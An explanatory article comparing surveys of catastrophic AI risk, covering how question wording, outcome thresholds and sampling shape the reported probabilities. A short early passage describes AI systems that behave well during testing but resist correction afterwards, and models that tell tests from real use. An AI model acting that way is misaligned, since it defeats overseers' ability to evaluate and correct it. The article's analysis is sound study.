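# How beliefs about catastrophic AI risk differ by country, discipline and sector

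## What the surveys measure

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes harm on a very large scale, up to and including human extinction. Since 2016, several research groups have asked machine-learning researchers, economists, policy experts, company staff, forecasters and members of the public to estimate this chance. Their answers range from well under 1% to 25% or more.

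Part of that spread is disagreement, and part of it comes from differences in the questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that in 2022 a group of superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. In 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 10% to 25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). But he named no date, and he included both faults in the AI itself and harm that people, organisations and states might do with it. Figures of this kind are informally called p(doom), a person's probability that AI leads to extinction or something comparable.

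### How AI could cause a catastrophe

The simplest route is misuse, in which a person, group or state deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for instance by designing a pathogen or writing software that disables a power grid. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that one motivated person with AI's help might do what used to take a team of experts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with contributions from over 100 experts, notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

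Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. Developers can fail to specify what they want, or training can leave a system with goals they did not intend. A capable enough system might then behave well during testing and resist correction afterwards. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes dangerous abilities easier to miss before release.

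A more mundane route to catastrophe is an accident in a critical system, where software that runs part of an electricity network or a financial market makes an error that spreads faster than the operators can contain it. Conflict is another route, through weapons that choose their own targets or a race in which rival states and companies deploy systems before testing them properly. Grey and Segerie treat accidents and races mainly as factors that make misuse and loss of control more likely and more severe. They also describe slow routes with no single disaster, such as a steady concentration of power.

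A survey question can cover every route to catastrophe or only some. One question from AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project on the future of AI, covers only catastrophes that follow from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Someone who worries far more about people using AI to engineer a pandemic than about losing control of AI should give a lower probability in answer to that question than to one about AI in general.

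### The ladder of outcomes

The most severe outcome is extinction, meaning that no humans are left. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), experts and superforecasters debated risks to humanity and forecast how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100.

A broader definition adds outcomes that people might survive. AI Impacts asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Under disempowerment, humans may live on but permanently lose control over their future to machines or to a regime that nobody can remove. The phrase "extinction-level outcome" covers both cases. In its *FAQ* on method, AI Impacts explains that it chose the broad wording to capture scenarios that are effectively the end of humanity. It acknowledges that, as a result, nobody can tell how much of an answer refers to literal extinction. Some respondents'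 written comments mention other outcomes, which suggests that literal extinction may account for a small share.

A less severe threshold is a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today means more than 800 million deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute uses this threshold in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts and superforecasters that it has run since 2025. Grey and Segerie similarly define harm that affects about a tenth of humanity as catastrophic if civilisation can eventually recover, and existential if it cannot.

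The MIT Delphi study, which MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran in late 2025, sets a much lower bar for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) define an outcome as catastrophic if it causes, for example, more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars of damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. They warn that these thresholds may not be equivalent, since a permanent authoritarian order might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The money threshold is the easiest to imagine reaching, since the FBI reported nearly 21 billion dollars of losses from cyber-enabled crime for 2025 alone.

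LEAP uses an even lower threshold, an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. A single airliner crash can kill 50 people.

The word "catastrophe" in two headlines can refer to death tolls that differ by a factor of 800, and people's answers change a great deal with the definition used. The definitions also don't always nest inside one another. Permanent disempowerment need not kill anyone, so it can satisfy the AI Impacts wording and miss LEAP's 10% death threshold. A decline to extinction over several centuries could also miss that threshold in every five-year window. A person may therefore give the AI Impacts outcome a higher probability than the LEAP outcome without contradiction.

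### What the probability of a one-off event means

A respondent's estimate of the chance of human extinction is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly that person expects it to happen. Nobody can calculate this chance from past cases, as an insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting fires in thousands of similar houses. Someone who answers 5% regards extinction as about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of twenty.

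An estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe can be incoherent even though there is no record of past outcomes to check it against. The chance of extinction within 100 years cannot exceed the chance of extinction ever, and the chance of extinction cannot exceed the chance of extinction or disempowerment. Accuracy is harder to judge. Superforecasters earn that title through their record on questions that resolve within months or years, but it is uncertain whether their skill carries over to questions about 2100. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

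Some researchers think that asking AI researchers for probabilities does more harm than good. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that it treats AI researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hides the variety and uncertainty of their views. In their own survey, which University College London (UCL) ran in 2024, they asked an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" AI Impacts replies that policy always rests on guesses about the future, so it is better to have many informed people's guesses in the open. It adds that these guesses refute the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried, though the exact numbers deserve little trust.

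A large set of probabilities is useful evidence of what researchers believe but a weak measurement of the danger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the related point that past forecasters tended to predict human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they made the forecast, though there are few data behind this pattern. UCL's question ranks worries and doesn't give their probabilities, so a researcher could think extinction 10% likely and still name misinformation because it is already happening.

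A usable probability needs a time limit and a statement of its assumptions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several personal estimates that can't be compared directly because they differ in these respects. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

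Williams's figure is a conditional forecast, the probability of an outcome assuming that something else happens first. Surveys contain many of these. AI Impacts asks respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point, and then to judge its long-run effect on humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute asks for separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. Readers also need the probability of the condition to calculate an overall probability.

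Researchers can summarise the same survey answers by the median, the mean or the share of people above some threshold. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The mean is the ordinary average, and a minority of very high answers can pull it well above the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when 1,321 AI researchers answered one AI Impacts question on extinction or disempowerment in October 2023, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Grace and colleagues found that 47% of those researchers gave 10% or more. All of these figures are accurate, but each would give a reader a different impression.

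### The main surveys

Results can be published more than two years after respondents answer, and AI changes quickly in that time, so the relevant dates are those in the second column of the table. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the fourth wave of its survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports LEAP's ninth wave, which included the questions on catastrophe.

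| Survey | Dates of answers | Published | Who answered | Form of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, first wave | 2016 | 2018 | 352 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences | Probabilities for five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", adding to 100% |
| AI Impacts, second wave | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | 2022 | 738 authors from the same two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | The five outcomes, plus one of two direct questions on extinction or disempowerment |
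| XPT | 2022 | 2023 | 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear or biological risk, 15 general experts on existential risk | Probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 |
| AI Impacts, third wave | 5 to 24 October 2023 | 2024; journal article October 2025 | 2,778 authors from five conferences and one journal | The five outcomes, plus one of three direct questions |
| UCL | 20 June to 22 July 2024 | March 2026 | 4,260 authors of AI papers on the repository arXiv | An open question, lists to tick, degrees of agreement; no probabilities |
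| AI Impacts, fourth wave | 2024 | After October 2025 | 1,580 authors from leading AI venues | Almost the same as in 2023 |
| MIT Delphi study | Late 2025 | June 2026 | 272 international AI experts | For each of 24 risks, probabilities spread over five steps of severity up to 2030, with and without new safeguards |
| LEAP, ninth wave | 19 May to 10 June 2026 | 2026 | AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, as separate groups | Probability of a defined event by 2030, 2050 or 2100, under slow and rapid AI progress |

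The surveys differ as much in how people answered as in wording. AI Impacts respondents answer alone and spend about 15 minutes on the whole questionnaire. In the MIT study, experts answered in three rounds, and after each they could read one another's anonymous reasons and revise their ratings. Saeri and colleagues chose this procedure, known as the Delphi method, to remove disagreements that come only from misunderstood definitions while limiting the influence of status and conformity. The experts' answers therefore partly reflect discussion, as do those of the XPT forecasters, who debated one another.

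The 24 risks in the MIT study also overlap. An AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon fits under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", so adding the 24 probabilities would not give the total risk.

### Country, discipline and sector

The surveys assign researchers to countries or regions in different ways, so "Chinese researchers" refers to different people depending on the survey. AI Impacts compares regions by where respondents took their undergraduate degree, while the UCL survey by O'Donovan and colleagues asked for the country in which they work. If a researcher took her first degree in Beijing and now works at a company in California, AI Impacts counts her under Asia, together with graduates from India, Japan and South Korea, and the UCL survey counts her under the United States.

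The surveys also define discipline loosely. AI Impacts counts anyone who published at one of its chosen venues as an AI researcher. The UCL team sampled authors from four computer-science categories on arXiv, which brought in scientists from other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI. LEAP's experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and an economist at an AI company could plausibly belong to two of those groups. Sector usually means the current employer, so a professor who left a company last year counts as an academic.

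Each respondent has a country, a discipline and a sector, and these tend to be correlated. If a survey's company researchers work mostly in the United States while its academics are spread over many countries, an apparent gap between companies and universities may be a gap between countries. Comparing company and university researchers within one country avoids this problem but leaves far fewer respondents. In the UCL survey, 3,765 people named the country where they work, and 8% of them, about 300, named China. Across the whole sample, 23% worked in industry or government. If that share held in China, about 70 respondents there would work in industry or government, and all of them had published in English and answered an English questionnaire.

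## What machine-learning researchers answer

The AI Impacts survey is the longest-running record of what machine-learning researchers believe about catastrophic AI risk. AI Impacts announced the newest wave, from 2024, under the headline "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", but the brief announcement contains no probabilities. The October 2023 answers are the best documented, and AI Impacts has published a paper, a summary and a reanalysis of them.

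### The question with five outcomes

Each respondent divides 100% probability among the five long-run outcomes, assuming that high-level machine intelligence exists. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the medians for the 2016 wave: 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad.

These medians add up to only 80% because AI Impacts took the median answer for each outcome separately. There may be no respondent who gave that exact set of numbers. Opinion still clearly leans positive, with 45 points on good outcomes and 15 on bad ones.

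The question about five outcomes gives human extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome, so an answer of 5% may refer partly to futures in which people survive. The direct question about extinction or disempowerment had a median of 5% or 10% in 2023, depending on which of three wordings a respondent saw. Nearly everyone who took part in 2023 answered both questions, so their answers can be checked against each other. According to AI Impacts, 97% answered the question about five outcomes and 95% answered some version of the direct question.

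### A median that did not move

The median probability that researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Almost all the questions stayed the same across these surveys, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so new wording can't have hidden a change. But a constant median doesn't prove that researchers' opinions stayed the same over those seven years, which included the release of ChatGPT.

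The median answer can stay at 5% even when opinion shifts somewhat in either direction, because many respondents choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%. In 2023, 42% of respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 5%, many of them at exactly zero. Another 20% gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and the remaining 38% gave 10% or more, some of them much more. For the median to fall below 5%, another 8% of the sample would have had to drop below that figure. For it to reach 10%, another 12% would have had to move up to 10% or more.

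The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the median stayed at 5%. The lower half of the sample can account for at most 2.5 points of that fall, and only if everyone in it had gone from 5% to zero. So at least half of the fall came from the upper half, where very high answers became rarer or lower.

The fall in the mean is weak evidence that individual researchers became calmer. AI Impacts widened its list of venues from two to six between these waves, and the people who joined the sample may have been less alarmed than those already in it. AI Impacts also describes the answers on existential risk before and after the expansion as similar. The steady median is somewhat better evidence that no large change took place, at least up to October 2023.

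As a group, the 2023 respondents put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 respondents had, and a 10% chance on its arrival by 2027. Their estimate of when all occupations could be automated was 2116, compared with 2164 in the 2022 survey. They were no more worried on the question with five outcomes, even though they expected less time to make such machines safe.

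Part of the explanation may be that researchers did not picture such machines arriving suddenly. According to the "intelligence explosion" argument for rapid change, AI able to do AI research would improve itself, and each improvement would speed up the next. In the 2016 wave, 29% of respondents thought this argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% thought the chances about even, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance within thirty. Someone who expects the adjustment to take three decades has a reason to stay at 5% even when the expected start date moves closer.

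That is a conjecture about the 2023 respondents, based on what respondents said in 2016. Still, if researchers come to think an intelligence explosion is likely, their estimates of the probability of catastrophe could rise even if they don't change their view of when the machines will arrive.

### Hope and fear in the same answer

In the 2023 wave, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. These answers fit poorly with the division of AI researchers into optimists and "doomers" that is common in public debate.

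Most of the researchers leaned towards good outcomes, and 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. These two majorities overlap heavily. Among those who leaned towards good outcomes, 48% also gave extremely bad ones at least a 5% chance. This group is 33% of the whole sample and more than half of the 58%.

Suppose a researcher gives 35% to an extremely good future, 25% to a good one, 20% to a neutral one, 10% to a bad one and 10% to an extremely bad one. She considers a good outcome three times as likely as a bad one, but she is also among the 38% who gave 10% or more to something like extinction.

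Among researchers who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% still gave an extremely good future at least a 5% chance. In its summary of the survey wave, AI Impacts concludes that few researchers are confident optimists or confident pessimists, and that those with high hopes usually have grave concerns too.

Some of this hedging may come from the question format. Respondents given five boxes to fill in may put a few points in each, and someone with no firm view can easily leave 5% in the last box because zero looks reckless. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), which did not use this format, sorted 2,352 AI scientists into groups by attitude. The largest group, at 40.9%, was "ambivalent", meaning that its members held both favourable and unfavourable views, which is different from having no view.

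Attitudes are also less specific than forecasts. A scientist may be ambivalent because they love what AI does for medicine but fear what it will do to jobs, and may never have thought about extinction. The study is therefore good evidence that mixed feelings are common among AI scientists, but poor evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is.

Researchers' concerns extend well beyond extinction. In 2023, AI Impacts asked them how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, including misinformation, inequality, and AI in the hands of authoritarian rulers or dangerous groups. For each scenario, at least a third of respondents thought "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted, and for six of them more than half did. In the UCL survey, which O'Donovan and colleagues ran in the summer of 2024, respondents could name only one worry, and 3% named existential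 risk.

These results are compatible because the UCL question ranks worries and does not measure probabilities. Together, the 3% and 58% figures suggest that researchers neither dismiss the danger nor think mainly about it.

### More safety research, but no agreement on speed

Researchers largely agree that research on reducing the risks of AI should have a higher priority. In 2023, 70% of the AI Impacts respondents said so, up from 47% in 2016. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a separate survey of machine-learning researchers conducted in 2019, found that 68% agreed.

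Most of the rise in the share of researchers who want safety research to have more priority had happened by 2019, about three years before ChatGPT made AI widely known. The share has since stayed at about 70%, but the question asks whether safety research should have more priority than it has today, and the field has grown since 2019. A researcher who in 2016 wanted as much safety research as there was in 2023 would have asked for more in 2016 but, with the same views, not in 2023. Demand for safety work may therefore have grown even though the share has not.

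The majority is also large partly because the 2019 questionnaire defined AI safety broadly. It described the field as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which hardly any engineer opposes. A researcher who wants medical software to fail less often can ask for "much more" safety work without believing that AI might kill everyone. Respondents' familiarity with the field was only moderate on average, on a scale from never having heard of it to having worked on it. The 70% therefore measures support for making AI reliable and controllable in general, and is only an upper limit on the share who want more safety work because of extinction risk.

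Machine-learning researchers disagree about how fast AI should progress. In 2023, AI Impacts asked them whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity's future. About 35% preferred a slower pace and 27% the current one, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is*. That leaves about 38% who preferred a faster pace. About three times as many respondents wanted much faster progress (15.6%) as wanted much slower progress. The Decoder, a news site, treats these answers as a verdict on whether AI development needs a pause, but the question did not offer a pause as a choice.

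If 70% of researchers wanted more safety research and 65% did not want progress to slow, at least 35% held both views. That is at least half of those who wanted more safety research. The two views are compatible, since someone may think too few people work on the risks but also believe that safety research needs capable systems to study, or that each year of delay prolongs illnesses AI could help cure. Others who want more safety research hold that it can't catch up unless progress slows. The figures on how much to prioritize safety research don't distinguish these two groups, which would disagree about almost any law meant to restrain AI companies.

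The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a report on the future of AI research published in March 2025. Asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. But 70% opposed halting AGI research until there is a way to fully control such systems. 82% thought that AGI systems developed by private companies should be publicly owned.

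Of the same respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up existing methods would produce general intelligence, which helps to explain the reluctance to halt research. People who hold that view have little reason to stop current work out of fear that it will lead to general intelligence, whatever they think of the danger of general intelligence itself. Their answers concerned methods up to early 2025, and they might answer differently after the progress of 2026. The association did not ask for a probability of catastrophe, so its survey can show caution among AI researchers but cannot be compared with the 5% median.

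More recent evidence suggests that support for slowing down has grown considerably. Sandle (November 2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems of the day. This compares with the 35% who wanted a slower pace in October 2023.

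Differences in the questions may explain some of the gap. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about AI progress as a whole, including uses such as cancer screening and translation, and a researcher may want frontier systems to slow down without wanting the same for the rest of the field. The option of stopping also attracts people who would not be satisfied with any slower pace. The two surveys also drew on different groups of researchers, so the difference between 35% and more than half is better evidence of direction than of size.

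Sandle presents the result as a sign that unease about the pace of AI is "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners". Researchers' beliefs about the danger are older, since the median researcher in the AI Impacts series already gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance in 2016. Their willingness to act on such a belief by slowing down may be newer. The title of his article also lists self-improving systems first among the causes of alarm. These systems are central to the intelligence explosion argument, which half of the 2016 respondents considered unlikely to be correct.

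In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier development (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). They wanted a way to slow down in case the risks outpace human oversight, which is a more limited demand than an immediate slowdown. A researcher who was content with the pace of development in 2023 could have signed without changing her mind. The statement also doesn't show what share of staff agree with it, because it doesn't count those who declined to sign or never saw it.

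## How the wording of a question changes the answer

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a change of wording or format that should not matter. Many other changes of wording turn one question into another, so two surveys can report very different numbers without anyone being inconsistent. Both kinds of change are common in surveys on catastrophic AI risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys, and AI Impacts deliberately varies its own questions to measure how large the effects are.

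### One worry or one probability

For the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues had no ready-made list of people to invite, so they built one from 43,325 AI articles that appeared on arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. They identified 165,226 authors and wrote to a random 99,516 of them. Of the 4,260 people in the final dataset, 3,718 wrote a response to the open question about their greatest worry.

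The team sorted the answers by hand because topic-sorting software proved unhelpful. One researcher drew up 65 categories from a tenth of the answers, and the team reduced them to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories. Malicious use was the largest, with 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job loss (7.1%). About 126 people, or 3.4%, gave answers that were sorted under existential risk.

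That figure does not contradict a median probability of 5%, since a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something she considers nearly certain. AI Impacts' own data show the same pattern. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of their respondents to rate the eleven scenarios mentioned earlier. The spread of false information caused the most worry, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, while a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh. The sample's median member gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance. Grace and colleagues say they cannot tell whether a respondent rated a scenario highly because it would be disastrous or because it is likely.

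O'Donovan and colleagues also gave the UCL respondents a list of possible harms to tick, taken from a survey of the British public. The three most popular were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. In the same people's free-text answers, privacy came to 4.0%, security to 1.2% and fraud to 0.9%. Some worries about cybercrime were probably counted as malicious use, but people clearly tick things that they would not have written down first. Human extinction would probably draw more than 3.4% if it were on a list.

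The figure for existential risk looks smaller because O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. AI Impacts, by contrast, treats extinction and permanent disempowerment as one outcome. One answer that O'Donovan and colleagues put under disempowerment, about humans losing out as AI systems gain agency and capability, comes close to describing that outcome.

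The four categories add up to 10.4%, but some answers were given more than one code, so the share of people behind them is between 4.0% and 10.4%. The overlap is probably small. The four codes for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers had at least one of them. If the overlap is similar here, a little under 10% of researchers gave an answer about advanced AI going wrong. Not all of them had a catastrophe in mind. One answer under "alignment and control" is about high-stakes decisions made with AI that may not share our interests, which could apply to a hospital or a bank.

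Other catastrophic worries may be counted in categories that have nothing to do with advanced AI. The team sorted answers mostly by cause and hardly at all by severity, so fear of an engineered pandemic belongs under malicious use, along with fear of spam. The 3.4% is therefore the share who wrote about a threat to human existence as such. The share whose greatest worry is a very large disaster is probably higher, but it can't be calculated from the published table.

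Karanam, the main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories. She also says that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future systems. Her subtitle is nevertheless "Our survey suggests not". The data support a narrower conclusion, that few researchers put the existential threat first.

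O'Donovan and colleagues object to more than the choice of numbers in probability questions. They argue that such questions impose a frame on respondents, who can say how likely extinction is but not that another danger matters more or that the whole exercise is misguided. They point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. They also cite research in the sociology of technology suggesting that the people closest to a technology tend to be more uncertain about it than people one step removed, and a single percentage hides that uncertainty.

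AI Impacts replies that half of its respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction, even as an example. It agrees that a trustworthy quantitative model would be better than a poll, but defends collecting guesses on the grounds that no such model exists.

The UCL question also imposes a frame, because it limits people to one worry. If every researcher in the sample raised their probability of extinction from 1% to 10%, the 3.4% figure might hardly change. The objection about framing is a good reason to distrust the precision of the 5% median, but not to replace it with 3%.

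### Three ways to ask about extinction

In 2023 AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of its direct question. Half saw a broad version about the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A quarter saw a version that named human inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause. The other quarter saw the broad version with a 100-year limit. The table also includes the five-outcome question, which everyone received.

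| Wording, October 2023 | Respondents | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, as one of five | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

If the group had answered consistently, its median for extinction from losing control of AI would be no higher than its median for extinction caused by AI advances in general. The broader question includes loss of control as well as other causes, such as a war fought with AI-designed weapons that obey their owners. But the median for the narrower question was twice as high.

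Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no one gave contradictory answers. But random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the difference comes either from the wording or from chance. Psychologists call a similar mistake the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a detailed story more probable than a more general one that includes it. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to picture. Some respondents may also have misread the question as asking how likely extinction is once control has failed, which is a much higher probability.

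The doubling of the median exaggerates the effect, however. Answers cluster at round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few more people answer 10% or higher. The share who did so rose from 47% to 51%, just enough to move the median. A four-point difference between groups of this size could arise by chance roughly one time in ten. But the medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022, with 149 and 162 respondents, which makes pure chance less likely.

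More worryingly, the estimates did not fall when the question was narrowed. If researchers had started from their overall estimate and subtracted misuse, war and accidents, their answers to the narrower question should have been clearly lower. Many seem to have reported a general sense of how dangerous AI is, whichever version they saw. Adding a time limit did lower some estimates, as it logically should. When asked about the next 100 years, 41% gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% when there was no limit, but the median stayed at 5%.

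AI Impacts concludes that the median of at least 5% is robust to the wording. The result does hold despite the small differences among these four wordings, but all four come from one team, mention extinction and ask for a percentage, so they cannot show what a different format would have produced.

Some wording changes have no effect. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts described safety research to half of the respondents with four examples, and for the other half added a fifth example about bias in AI. Grace and colleagues found that the extra example did not affect how much respondents wanted to prioritize safety research, even though bias is a more familiar problem than most of those that safety researchers study.

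A question can also change when another team reuses it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that organisers at Harvard put the broad question to their audience more than two years after AI Impacts had used it. They added the word "unimpeded" in brackets and offered ranges to tick instead of a space for a number. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers. Most of the gap may have nothing to do with the wording, because the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject and AI had advanced a great deal in between. The effect of the added word cannot be separated from the effects of the other differences.

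### A lower bar and a shorter horizon

The MIT Delphi study worded almost every part of its question differently from AI Impacts. For each risk within their expertise, Saeri and colleagues asked experts to spread their probability over five levels of severity, for the period from late 2025 to late 2030. Between 1 and 99 casualties counted as "substantial" harm, up to a million deaths as "severe", and more than a million as "catastrophic". For financial losses, "severe" ended at 10 billion dollars and "catastrophic" began at 100 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of 50 billion had to round it up or down.

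The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments continue their existing practices. The highest averages were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the centralisation of power. These numbers are two to four times the AI Impacts median, even though they cover only five years instead of the whole future.

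The experts in the MIT study were not necessarily more pessimistic, because their questions set a much lower threshold for catastrophe, which raises the probability, though they also covered a shorter period, which lowers it. AI Impacts' questions would not count a disaster that killed two million people, because humanity would survive and keep control of its future. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe as about 800 million deaths. Forecasters there gave between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030, so the top figure in the MIT study is at least 60 times as high. Saeri and colleagues attribute the gap to the definitions, but some of it may come from differences between the two groups of people.

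The number 18 also combines very different events. The experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of a catastrophic outcome, though it's hard to see how it could kill a million people by 2030. They may have had in mind the collapse of democratic institutions or a financial panic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an expert may have chosen whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss, and that two experts may have imagined different routes to the same step.

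They also warn that small changes to the thresholds could move individual risks across the 10% line, which they chose only as a convenient level for comparison. The experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. It would be 85% if the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, but the risks overlap, so they are not independent.

Experts then repeated the exercise for a second scenario, in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The estimates fell for every risk, with dangerous capabilities dropping to 12% and competition between developers from 17% to 7%, but all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more and five remained above 10%. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they feared that a concrete figure, such as a share of national income, would anchor the answers. As a result, one expert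 may have pictured a licensing system and another a few voluntary standards, so the drop from 17% to 7% averages over unspecified policies.

The form of the answer also mattered within this study. The risk of overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, but twentieth when experts in the field rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's expertise may stand out more, or that people care about things the severity scale doesn't measure.

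### High-level machine intelligence by 2047, full automation by 2116

The clearest framing effects in the AI Impacts survey concern dates. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence, which they defined by tasks, and others about full automation of labour, when unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job, and full automation should become possible no later than high-level machine intelligence.

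The 2023 respondents saw an even chance by 2047 under one wording and by 2116 under the other, a gap of 69 years. The gap was 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022. It cannot be a quirk of one sample, since it persisted after the survey was enlarged and ChatGPT was released.

Two features of the questionnaire may contribute to the gap. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about surgeons and the jobs most resistant to machines probably leads people to give a later date. Also, only the question about high-level machine intelligence told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. But this could explain a difference of seven decades only if respondents expected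 very severe wars or collapses. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

For a third estimate, respondents judged how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they began working in it. Grace and colleagues projected that rate forward, and the median projection reached human level in 19 years, closer to the 24 years for high-level machine intelligence than to the 93 for full automation. This is some reason to prefer the earlier of those two dates, though the projections concern single areas of AI, and the last part of the way to human level may be harder than the first.

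The format of the answer also affects forecasts. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how many years it would take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. It asked the other half how likely the milestone was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

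The commonly cited forecast of 2047 combines answers to two question formats. People asked to name the years by which the machines would have a 50% and a 90% chance of arriving pointed to about 2040, while people asked for the chance of arrival within a set period, such as 20 years, pointed to about 2057. One possible explanation is that naming a year requires accepting that the machines will come, whereas someone asked about the next 20 years can express doubt with a low number. Even the later date implied a shorter wait than the 37 years that the 2022 respondents gave overall, but the 17-year gap between the formats is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between the two surveys.

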